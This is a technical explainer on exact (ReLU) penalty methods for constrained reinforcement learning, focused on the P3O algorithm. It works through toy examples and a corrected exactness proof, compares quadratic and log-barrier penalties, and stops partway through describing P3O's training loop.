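# Exact penalty methods for constrained policy optimization with PPO

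## What problem is the penalty meant to solve?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds one or more numerical costs and requires their expected totals to stay at or below fixed limits. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm for this constrained problem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm, called P3O, adds a penalty to the loss of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method. The penalty is zero while the expected cost is within its limit and grows in proportion to any excess. Two unrelated algorithms are also called P3O. Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019) designed one, in *P3O*, to mix on-policy with off-policy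 data, and *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the other, which trains language models on pairwise preferences.

The usual motivation is safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or the plant, or hurt someone nearby, while learning by trial and error to assemble a new product. A designer could in principle write these harms into the reward, but would then have to decide how many finished products a broken gripper is worth. A limit on expected damage is easier to state and to check afterwards.

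### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and pays a reward $R$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters $\theta$. The return is the sum of all rewards along a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The agent's objective is the expected return:

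$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $C_t$ at each step and a cost limit $d$. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as $J_R(\pi)$, with $C_t$ in place of $R_t$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the cost limit or, when there are several costs, the limit on each. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Achiam and colleagues brought the definition into deep reinforcement learning, and recent work such as *CSPO* (2026) still uses essentially the same one.

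The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy can be feasible under a limit of 25 and still produce an occasional episode with a cost of 200, provided the other episodes have low enough costs. The definition also doesn't require every policy tried during training to be feasible. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes "safe exploration", where the constraint must hold throughout training, from "safe convergence", where only the final policy has to meet it. P3O can start from any policy, so a run can begin well above the limit.

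Linear programming can solve a CMDP directly when there are few states and the transition probabilities are known. When a neural network controls a robot, there are too many states and the transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm has to improve the policy from sampled experience.

A CMDP with one state and one decision is enough to show most of what follows. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.4. If the policy takes the risky action with probability $p$, expected reward and expected cost both equal $p$, so the best feasible policy has $p = 0.4$. Both deterministic policies are poor, since $p = 1$ exceeds the limit and $p = 0$ gets no reward.

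### How PPO changes a policy

Improving a policy $\pi$ requires knowing which actions are better than its average behavior. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ measures this as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, minus the expected return from following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. In the two-action example, a policy with $p = 0.2$ has an average reward of 0.2, so the risky action has an advantage of 0.8 and the safe action has an advantage of −0.2. Cost advantages are defined the same way, so a positive value means that the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average.

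Advantages matter because they add up exactly to the difference between two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what later authors call the performance difference lemma. In notation adapted from Achiam and colleagues, for any new policy $\pi'$ and old policy $\pi$,

$$J_R(\pi') = J_R(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi'}(s)\,\pi'(a|s)}{1-\gamma}\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

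Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted (it is unrelated to the cost limit $d$). The example has only one decision, so the denominator $1-\gamma$ drops out. Moving from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.3$ gives $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times (-0.2) = 0.1$, which equals the gain in reward. The same identity holds for costs.

The algorithm can't sample states from $d^{\pi'}$ because it only has data from the old policy, so it averages over the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues note that the resulting estimate agrees with the true difference to first order in the policy's parameters. It is a good approximation for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

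PPO is one way of keeping the changes small. In each update it collects data with the current policy and then takes many gradient steps on that same data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the probability ratio $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$, which is 1 at the start of an update, and maximize the clipped surrogate

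$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta) A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right],$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

In the two-action example with an old policy at $p = 0.2$, raising $p$ to 0.24 brings the risky action's ratio to 1.2 and its term to $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$. Raising $p$ further to 0.3 brings the ratio to 1.5, but clipping keeps the term at 0.96, so samples of the risky action no longer push $p$ upwards. Samples of the safe action still do, because their advantage is negative and the objective keeps improving as their probability falls, until their own ratio reaches 0.8 at $p = 0.36$. By then the risky action's ratio is 1.8. Clipping removes the incentive separately for each sample and does not hold the ratio inside the band. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026)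 also warns, in general terms, that clipping is neither a hard trust region (a firm bound on how far one update can move the policy) nor a safety guarantee.

Clipping still works well. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result on each task 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mostly because of a low score on one task.

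None of this takes any notice of cost. Left to itself, PPO would drive $p$ in the two-action example towards 1.

### Cost as a price

The classical way to bring the constraint in is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. Its value at the constrained optimum, $\lambda^*$, is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit is loosened. In the two-action example, raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the best attainable reward from 0.4 to 0.5, so $\lambda^* = 1$. If the limit were 2, no policy could exceed it, and $\lambda^*$ would be zero.

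Many algorithms adjust the multiplier during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which alternates between improving the policy and updating $\lambda$, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. A simpler approach is to fix a weight $w$ and train on the reward $R - wC$. The constraint is then no longer separate from the reward, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used without modification.

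In the two-action example, no penalty weight $w$ singles out the correct policy, $p = 0.4$. The objective becomes $p - wp = (1-w)p$, which is linear in $p$. With $w = 0.99$ it increases with $p$, so the best policy is $p = 1$, which incurs two and a half times the permitted cost. With $w = 1.01$ it decreases with $p$, so the best policy is $p = 0$, which leaves the whole cost allowance unused. At exactly $w = 1$ it is constant, so every $p$ is equally good. Since $\lambda^* = 1$, even setting $w$ to exactly $\lambda^*$ does not identify the right policy.

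The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through nearly the same example (minimize $x$ subject to $x \ge 1/2$) and concludes, "Simple scalarization using optimal Lagrangian multipliers does not work." The reason is that any finite decision process with a single reward, such as $R - wC$, has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained process may have an optimum that only a randomized policy can reach.

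The same trouble can arise when the agent makes more than one decision. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain et al., 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Now suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can, and too little in the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy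 earns the same reward, including those that don't meet the time requirements.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a worse example from outside reinforcement learning. The problem is to minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a level between 0 and 1. With $c \sin x$ added to the objective, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$ for every coefficient $c$ below 1 and at $x = 0$ for every $c$ above 1. At $c = 1$ only these two endpoints tie. The right answer lies between them, and the curvature of the objective prevents it from being a minimum for any $c$, whereas in the two-action example it was among the tied policies.

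A fixed weight can work in some problems, but finding the right one requires solving the problem. Suppose the agent sets a dial $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns $\sqrt{x}$ at a cost of $x$, again with a limit of 0.4. A weight of about 0.79, which is $\lambda^*$ for this problem, makes $x = 0.4$ the only optimum. A guess of 0.7 gives a cost of 0.51, and a guess of 0.9 gives a cost of 0.31. Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning in general has this difficulty, because a coefficient sets a trade-off between objective and constraint, whereas the requirement specifies a level. To illustrate the usual search, they trained a network that had to set at least half of its parameters to zero. They needed seven full training runs to find a coefficient that came within one percentage point of the target.

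Zhang and colleagues also reject penalties in the reward because each penalty strength defines a different decision process. This would matter little if one of those processes had the right solution. The stronger objection, as the two-action example shows, is that sometimes none of them has the right solution as its only optimum.

### Charging only for the excess

P3O's penalty differs from a fixed reward weight in what it charges for. It leaves cost below the limit free and multiplies only the excess by a penalty coefficient $\kappa$. Setting aside for the moment the clipping and the sampled data, the objective is

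$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\right).$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is known in machine learning as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and elsewhere as a hinge. In the two-action example with $\kappa = 2$, the objective equals $p$ up to the limit of 0.4. Beyond the limit, each unit increase in $p$ adds 1 to the objective while the penalty subtracts 2, so the value drops to 0.3 at $p = 0.5$ and to −0.2 at $p = 1$. The objective therefore has a single peak, with value 0.4 at $p = 0.4$. Any $\kappa$ above 1 puts the peak in the same place, which is an instance of a classical theorem on exact penalties.

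It matters that the hinge acts on expected cost. If it were applied to each step's cost inside the reward, the risky action would incur a penalty of $\kappa \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.6\kappa$ and the safe action none, so the objective would be $(1 - 0.6\kappa)p$. This is again linear in $p$, so the best policy is $p = 1$ for $\kappa$ below about 1.67 and $p = 0$ above it. A per-step penalty cannot distinguish a policy that takes the risk four times in ten from one that takes it every time, because every risky step receives the same penalty. Telling them apart requires the average cost, which an algorithm has to estimate from a batch of experience.

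## Why does a ReLU penalty with a finite coefficient recover the constrained optimum?

Exceeding a cost limit can increase reward, so a penalty works if it always subtracts more than the violation adds. A very small violation adds $\lambda^*$, the Lagrange multiplier, in reward per unit of excess cost. If the reward is concave and the cost is convex, larger violations never add more per unit than that. Any coefficient above $\lambda^*$ therefore makes every violation a net loss.

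Let $v(u)$ be the best reward attainable under a cost limit of $u$. In the two-action example, $v(u) = u$ for limits up to 1. For the dial with reward $\sqrt{x}$ and cost $x$, $v(u) = \sqrt{u}$, which rises more and more slowly. The multiplier is the slope of $v$ at the actual limit $d$. Neither curve bends upwards, so each lies on or below its tangent line:

$$v(u) \le v(d) + \lambda^*(u - d).$$

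A penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of excess, with $\kappa > \lambda^*$, grows faster than this line rises.

If the reward is concave and the cost is convex, then $v$ is concave. To see why, suppose we have the best point under a limit $u_1$ and the best point under a limit $u_2$. Because the cost is convex, the point halfway between them has a cost no higher than the average of the two limits, so it is allowed under that average limit. Because the reward is concave, its reward is at least the average of $v(u_1)$ and $v(u_2)$. So $v$ at the average limit is at least the average of $v(u_1)$ and $v(u_2)$.

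### The theorem and its proof

Let $x$ range over a closed, bounded and convex set $X$, with a concave reward $f$ and a convex cost $g$. Suppose that at least one point of $X$ has a cost strictly below $d$ (Slater's condition). Let $x^*$ be a solution of the constrained problem, $\lambda^*$ its multiplier, and

$$P_\kappa(x) = f(x) - \kappa \max(0,\; g(x) - d).$$

Then, for every $\kappa > \lambda^*$, the maximizers of $P_\kappa$ over $X$ are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. Milosevic and colleagues give a compact proof in their appendix. It compares $x^*$ with an arbitrary point $\bar{x}$ that exceeds the limit:

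$$\begin{aligned}
P_\kappa(\bar{x}) &= f(\bar{x}) - \kappa\,(g(\bar{x}) - d) && (1)\\
&< f(\bar{x}) - \lambda^*(g(\bar{x}) - d) && (2)\\
&\le f(x^*) - \lambda^*(g(x^*) - d) && (3)\\
&= f(x^*) && (4)\\
&= P_\kappa(x^*) && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 holds because $\bar{x}$ is over the limit, so the hinge equals the excess. Line 2 replaces $\kappa$ with the smaller number $\lambda^*$, and the inequality is strict because the excess is positive.

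Line 3 relies on convexity. It requires $x^*$ to maximize the Lagrangian over all of $X$, including infeasible points, which is the tangent-line property of $v$ in other notation. Without concave $f$ and convex $g$, a distant infeasible point might have a higher Lagrangian. This is a real possibility when $x$ represents the parameters of a neural network.

Line 4 uses complementary slackness. At a constrained optimum, either the cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero, so $\lambda^*(g(x^*) - d) = 0$. Line 5 holds because $x^*$ is feasible, which makes the penalty zero there.

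So no infeasible point can maximize $P_\kappa$. On the feasible points $P_\kappa$ and $f$ are the same function, and therefore have the same maximizers.

We can put numbers to each line using the dial example, where $\lambda^*$ is about 0.79. The optimum is at the limit of 0.4 and earns 0.632. The infeasible setting $\bar{x} = 0.9$ earns 0.949 but exceeds the limit by 0.5, so with $\kappa = 1$ its penalized value is $0.949 - 0.5 = 0.449$. Reducing the coefficient to $\lambda^*$ raises that value to 0.553, still below 0.632.

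Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point strictly below the cost limit, guarantees that $\lambda^*$ is finite. If the dial's limit were 0, $x = 0$ would be the only feasible setting and the condition would fail. Because the slope of $\sqrt{x}$ is infinite at zero, no finite $\kappa$ would make $x = 0$ optimal. The penalized objective $\sqrt{x} - \kappa x$ would instead peak at $x = 1/(4\kappa^2)$, leaving a cost of 0.0025 when $\kappa = 10$.

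The two-action example does not have this problem when the limit is 0. Its reward rises at a constant rate of 1, so any $\kappa$ above 1 gives $p = 0$. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, proved a general version of this. If the objective is concave and finite on the whole space, a finite coefficient is enough when some point satisfies the linear constraints, possibly with equality, and the nonlinear ones strictly.

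### Where the theorem comes from

The result long predates its use in reinforcement learning. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, reviews its history and names the big-M method of linear programming as the likely precursor, though he is unsure whether it prompted the later work. That method adds an artificial variable $z \ge 0$ to a constraint, so that $g(x) \le d$ becomes $g(x) \le d + z$, and subtracts $M z$ from the objective for some large number $M$. The best choice of $z$ is the excess, $\max(0, g(x) - d)$, so the method is equivalent to a ReLU penalty with coefficient $M$. Mangasarian used this equivalence to show that $M$ must exceed the largest multiplier.

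Two papers published in 1967 gave the theorem for nonlinear problems. Eremin's *The method of “penalties” in convex programming*, which the journal received in May 1966, treats the convex case. By Burke's account, Eremin assumed that a multiplier exists and showed that the constrained optimum also optimizes the penalized problem once the coefficient exceeds that multiplier. Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* presents penalties mainly as a sequence of unconstrained problems, and observes that a single problem is enough in the concave case.

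Zangwill started from a strictly feasible point instead of a multiplier. For one constraint and a strictly feasible point $x_1$, his threshold is

$$\frac{f(x^*) - f(x_1) + 1}{d - g(x_1)}.$$

With $p = 0$ as the strictly feasible policy, this threshold is $1.4/0.4 = 3.5$ in the two-action example, where any coefficient above 1 is enough. The threshold is loose, but Burke considers the result somewhat deeper than Eremin's because it implies that a multiplier exists.

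Pietrzykowski (1969) removed the convexity assumption but reached a weaker conclusion. If $x^*$ is a strict local optimum and the gradients of the constraints there are linearly independent, then $x^*$ is also a strict local optimum of the penalized problem for every large enough coefficient. This result doesn't rule out better points elsewhere. Han and Mangasarian (1979) weakened the independence condition and allowed the penalty to combine several violations using any norm. Burke calls their paper perhaps the most widely cited on the subject.

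Burke showed that a local optimum of the constrained problem is also a local optimum of the penalized problem at some finite coefficient if and only if the constrained problem is "calm" there, meaning that relaxing the constraint slightly can't improve the objective at an unlimited rate. The dial problem meets this condition with a limit of 0.4 but not with a limit of 0.

### Why the coefficient must be strictly larger

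At $\kappa = \lambda^*$ the strict inequality in line 2 becomes an equality, so only half of the theorem holds. The constrained optimum still maximizes the penalized objective, but policies that violate the constraint can maximize it too. In the two-action example with $\kappa = 1$, the objective is $p$ up to the limit of 0.4 and $p - (p - 0.4) = 0.4$ beyond it, so every $p$ from 0.4 to 1 is a maximizer. This range includes both the correct policy, $p = 0.4$, and the policy that always takes the risky action, $p = 1$.

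In their exactness theorem for P3O, Zhang and colleagues claim that the constrained and penalized problems have the same solutions when $\kappa$ is at least the largest multiplier. This is false in the two-action example when $\kappa$ equals the largest multiplier. The first part of their proof shows that a constrained optimum is also an optimum of the penalized problem, which holds at equality as long as the constrained optimum also optimizes the Lagrangian. The second part is meant to show the converse, that every optimum of the penalized problem is feasible. They suppose that an infeasible policy minimizes the penalized loss, and derive that the constrained optimum's loss is less than or equal to that policy's. This is not a contradiction, because the two losses can be equal, as they are for $p = 0.4$ and $p = 1$ when $\kappa = 1$.

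A strict inequality repairs the proof. Mangasarian had proved this converse in 1983, noting that it did not seem to have appeared before with the largest multiplier as the threshold, and his argument shows why strictness matters. Let $\beta$ be the largest multiplier, let $\tilde{x}$ maximize the penalized objective at a coefficient $\kappa > \beta$, and let $h(\tilde{x})$ be the total amount by which $\tilde{x}$ exceeds its limits. Since $\tilde{x}$ is at least as good as $x^*$ at coefficient $\kappa$,

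$$f(\tilde{x}) - \kappa\, h(\tilde{x}) \ge f(x^*).$$

By the first half of the theorem, $x^*$ is at least as good as $\tilde{x}$ at coefficient $\beta$:

$$f(x^*) \ge f(\tilde{x}) - \beta\, h(\tilde{x}).$$

Adding the two gives $(\kappa - \beta)\, h(\tilde{x}) \le 0$. If $\kappa$ is larger than $\beta$, the excess must be zero. If they are equal, the inequality becomes $0 \le 0$ and doesn't constrain the excess.

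Burke states both cases correctly. When $\kappa = |\lambda|$, the constrained optimum is one of the penalized optima, and when $\kappa > |\lambda|$, the constrained and penalized problems have the same set of optima. The error recurs in the main text of Milosevic and colleagues, who write $\kappa \ge |\lambda|$ although the appendix theorem they rely on assumes $\kappa > \lambda^*$.

In practice the error is minor, since nobody is likely to pick a coefficient exactly equal to an unknown multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues say later in the paper that $\kappa$ must be larger. But a coefficient only just above the threshold is of limited use. At $\kappa = 1.01$, the policy $p = 1$ scores 0.394 and the correct policy scores 0.4, and sampling noise could easily hide that difference.

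### Several constraints

With several costs, P3O adds one hinge for each and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient:

$$f(x) - \kappa \sum_i \max(0,\; g_i(x) - d_i).$$

Each constraint has its own multiplier $\lambda_i^*$, and $\kappa$ must exceed the largest of them. The proof changes only at line 2, where $\kappa$ times the sum of the hinges must exceed $\sum_i \lambda_i^*(g_i(\bar{x}) - d_i)$. It does, because each constraint that $\bar{x}$ violates adds $\kappa$ times its excess to the first quantity and only $\lambda_i^*$ times its excess to the second. Each constraint that $\bar{x}$ satisfies adds zero to the first and zero or less to the second.

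Suppose the agent has a safe action and two risky ones. Action A gives a reward of 1 and incurs one unit of the first cost, which has a limit of 0.4. Action B gives a reward of 3 and incurs one unit of the second cost, which has a limit of 0.1. The best feasible policy takes A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1 and the safe action otherwise. The multipliers for the two cost limits are 1 and 3, respectively.

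A coefficient of 2.5 is larger than the first multiplier but smaller than the second. Raising the probability of B above 0.1 then adds 3 per unit to the reward and only 2.5 to the penalty, so the agent never takes the safe action and takes B with probability 0.6. It meets the first limit exactly but reaches six times the second limit. At $\kappa = 3.5$, both constraints hold and the correct policy is the only optimum.

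The largest-multiplier rule is specific to a sum of hinges. If the penalty depended only on the worst violation, exceeding both limits by the same amount would incur the same penalty as exceeding one, and $\kappa$ would have to exceed the sum of the multipliers, which is 4 here. Burke's theorem covers both cases by setting the threshold to the size of the multiplier vector in the norm dual to the one that measures the violations.

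If each constraint has its own coefficient, that coefficient only needs to exceed the constraint's multiplier. This would avoid using a coefficient of 3.5 for a constraint whose multiplier is 1, but there would be more coefficients to choose.

### Why a smooth penalty overshoots the limit

Squaring the hinge removes its corner and gives the quadratic penalty, an older and still common choice. In the two-action example the objective becomes

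$$p - \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\; p - 0.4)^2.$$

Above the limit its slope is $1 - \rho(p - 0.4)$, which is zero at

$$p = 0.4 + \frac{1}{\rho},$$

provided that this is at most 1. A coefficient of 10 gives $p = 0.5$, 100 gives 0.41 and 1,000 gives 0.401. The policy exceeds the limit at every finite $\rho$.

A ReLU penalty recovers the constrained optimum with a finite coefficient because its slope jumps from zero to $\kappa$ at the limit. When the constraint binds and $\lambda^*$ is positive, the reward is still rising at a rate of $\lambda^*$ per unit of cost as the cost reaches the limit. A penalty that is smooth there and zero below the limit has zero slope at the limit, so it can't offset this rise. Exceeding the limit by a small amount $\delta$ adds about $\lambda^*\delta$ to the reward and only about $\rho\delta^2/2$ to the penalty, which is smaller when $\delta$ is small enough. The optimum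 therefore moves past the limit until the penalty's slope reaches $\lambda^*$. The ReLU penalty can offset any reward slope between zero and $\kappa$ at the limit itself, so the optimum stays there.

Bertsekas (1975) gave a general criterion for when a penalty is exact in convex problems, which Burke summarizes. For a penalty $q(\delta)$ on an excess $\delta$, the starting slope is the limit of $q(\delta)/\delta$ as the excess shrinks to zero. This slope must be at least the multiplier for the penalty to be exact, and if it is strictly larger, the constrained and penalized problems have the same solutions. The starting slope is $\kappa$ for the hinge penalty and zero for the quadratic penalty.

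The criterion applies to penalties that depend only on the violation. *A new exact penalty function* (2002) adds a variable to the problem that controls both the penalty's weight and the smoothing of its corners. The resulting penalties are continuously differentiable, and they are exact under a nondegeneracy assumption.

The usual way to reduce the quadratic penalty's error is to solve a series of problems with rising coefficients. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and intuitive appeal, and contrasts it with exact penalties, which replace the series with a single unconstrained problem. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, brought the quadratic penalty to reinforcement learning. They maximized expected return while limiting its variance,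 and suggested solving the problem at one coefficient, then raising the coefficient and restarting from the previous solution.

Tightening the constraint can also offset the error. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to control a bioreactor, using quadratic penalties on constraints tightened by a safety margin. They tuned the margins by repeated simulation until the policy met the original constraints with a chosen probability. The margins were mainly meant to guard against random disturbances, but a margin can also offset the penalty's bias. In the two-action example, aiming for $0.4 - 1/\rho$ gives exactly 0.4. In general the right margin depends on $\lambda^*$, so a designer who doesn't know the multiplier has to search for the margin.

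Large quadratic coefficients also make the optimization harder. At $\rho = 1{,}000$, a gradient step taken from above the limit with a step size over 0.002 overshoots the maximum and lands farther from it than it started. With a hinge penalty and $\kappa = 2$, the penalized objective has slope $+1$ just below the limit and $-1$ just above. Because the slope doesn't shrink near the optimum, gradient steps with a fixed step size keep crossing it. Burke reports that this lack of smoothness made exact penalties controversial among algorithm designers, partly because it can prevent rapid convergence close to the solution.

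### Why a log barrier stops short

A barrier method puts the extra term inside the feasible region. With a logarithmic barrier of weight $t$, the objective in the two-action example is

$$p + t \log(0.4 - p).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 0.4, so the optimum has to stay below the limit. Setting the slope $1 - t/(0.4 - p)$ to zero gives

$$p = 0.4 - t$$

for any weight below 0.4. A weight of 0.1 leaves a quarter of the cost allowance unused. Milosevic and colleagues describe the same bias in general terms: adding a barrier changes the set of solutions, which can lower the reward.

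*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019), short for Interior-point Policy Optimization, applies this idea to PPO by adding a logarithmic barrier for each constraint to the clipped surrogate. The paper's barrier parameter is the reciprocal of the weight used here, and the paper plots the barrier for values of 20 and 50. In the two-action example, those values would give $p = 0.35$ and $p = 0.38$.

A smaller weight brings the policy closer to the limit, but it also makes the gradient change more abruptly near the optimum, where the curvature is $1/t$. *CSPO* describes this as steeper gradients near the boundary, although at any fixed distance from the limit a smaller weight gives a smaller gradient. The quadratic penalty has the same trade-off on the other side of the limit, with an error of $1/\rho$ and a curvature of $\rho$. With either method, getting within 0.001 of the correct policy takes a curvature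 of 1,000.

The barrier is conservative, which could justify some lost reward where violations are dangerous. But Zhang and colleagues object that it needs a feasible policy to start from, and a separate recovery procedure when there isn't one, because the logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the limit. Sampling can cause the same failure later in training. A policy with $p = 0.35$ is feasible, but in about one out of six batches of 100 decisions, it takes the risky action at least 40 times. The estimated cost is then at least 0.4, where the barrier is undefined.

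## How does P3O put the penalty into the PPO loss?

During an update, PPO can't measure the return or the cost of the policy it is optimizing, because it has data only from the previous policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the penalized objective using only terms they can estimate from that data.

### From the constrained problem to a penalized surrogate

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy at the start of an update. The performance difference lemma expresses the return and cost of any other policy $\pi$ through the advantages of $\pi_k$, so the CMDP becomes

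$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a|s)}{1-\gamma}\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a) \le d.$$

This step involves no approximation. The left side of the constraint equals $J_C(\pi)$, and an algorithm that could solve the problem would need only one update. Zhang and colleagues state that the solution always improves the return and satisfies the constraint, but the claim about the return requires $\pi_k$ to be feasible. In the two-action example, the solution from the infeasible policy $p = 0.6$ is $p = 0.4$, which lowers the return from 0.6 to 0.4.

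The old policy chose the actions in the data, so Zhang and colleagues weight each one by PPO's probability ratio $r(\theta)$. This turns an average over the old policy's actions into an average over the new policy's actions. They also multiply the constraint by $1-\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi_k}\left[r(\theta) A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + (1-\gamma)\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right) \le 0.$$

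The cost surrogate is the weighted average of cost advantages. It is an average per step, whereas $J_C$ is a discounted total, with discount weights that add up to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Multiplying the excess in total cost by $1-\gamma$ puts it on the same scale as the surrogate, so an excess of 5 becomes 0.05.

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), handles a similar constraint by solving a quadratic approximation of the problem. This requires second-derivative information about the policy, and a separate recovery step when no nearby policy is feasible. Zhang and colleagues instead move the constraint into the objective with a hinge, which leaves an unconstrained loss to minimize:

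$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi_k}\left[-r(\theta) A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + \kappa \max\left\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi_k}\left[r(\theta) A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + (1-\gamma)\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)\right\}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-(1-\gamma)$ times the original penalized objective, $J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max(0, J_C(\pi) - d)$. The reward and the penalty are scaled by the same factor, so $\kappa$ is still the reward subtracted per unit of cost above $d$, and its threshold is still $\lambda^*$.

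Zhang and colleagues then replace the new policy's state distribution $d^{\pi}$ with the old policy's, $d^{\pi_k}$, as in PPO. This introduces an error whose bound grows with $\kappa$. The substitution changes nothing in the two-action example, which has a single state. *CSPO* restates the P3O objective in this form, without clipping.

### Clipping the cost as well as the reward

Zhang and colleagues keep each update small by clipping both surrogates. With all averages taken over the old policy's states and actions, the loss is

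$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{P3O}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_R^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) + \kappa \max\left\{0,\; \mathcal{L}_C^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)\right\},$$

where the cost term is

$$\mathcal{L}_C^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left\{r(\theta) A_C,\; \text{clip}(r(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_C\right\}\right] + (1-\gamma)\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right).$$

The reward term, $\mathcal{L}_R^{\text{CLIP}}$, is PPO's clipped surrogate with its sign reversed. Schulman and colleagues describe the original surrogate as a pessimistic bound because it takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it never exceeds the unclipped estimate of the reward. The cost term takes the maximum instead, since a pessimistic estimate of cost should err upwards.

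Clipping limits how far a change in an action's ratio can lower the cost term. Making an action with above-average cost less likely lowers the estimated cost only until its ratio falls to $1-\epsilon$, and making an action with below-average cost more likely lowers the estimate only until its ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$. Changes that raise the estimated cost are not clipped.

The clipped cost surrogate is therefore never lower than the unclipped one. If the clipped penalty is zero, the unclipped surrogate also meets the limit. The true cost may still exceed the limit, because the surrogate is estimated from samples and uses the old policy's state distribution.

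Clipping can also slow the return to feasibility. Suppose the policy is over the cost limit and its costly actions are also its most rewarding. As the policy takes these actions less often, clipping soon stops the cost term from improving further, but the reward term keeps getting worse, because PPO clips the effect of a change in the probability ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

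### The training loop

One update of P3O goes as follows:

1. Run $\pi_k$ and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the reward and cost advantages, using separate neural networks that predict future reward and future cost from each state.
3. Take up to $N$ gradient steps on $\mathcal{L}^{\text{P3O}}$ with this data.
4. Refit the prediction networks to the observed totals.

In the published pseudocode, $\kappa$ changes after every gradient step in the third stage:

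$$\kappa \leftarrow \min\{\rho\kappa,\; \kappa_{\max}\}, \qquad \rho > 1.$$

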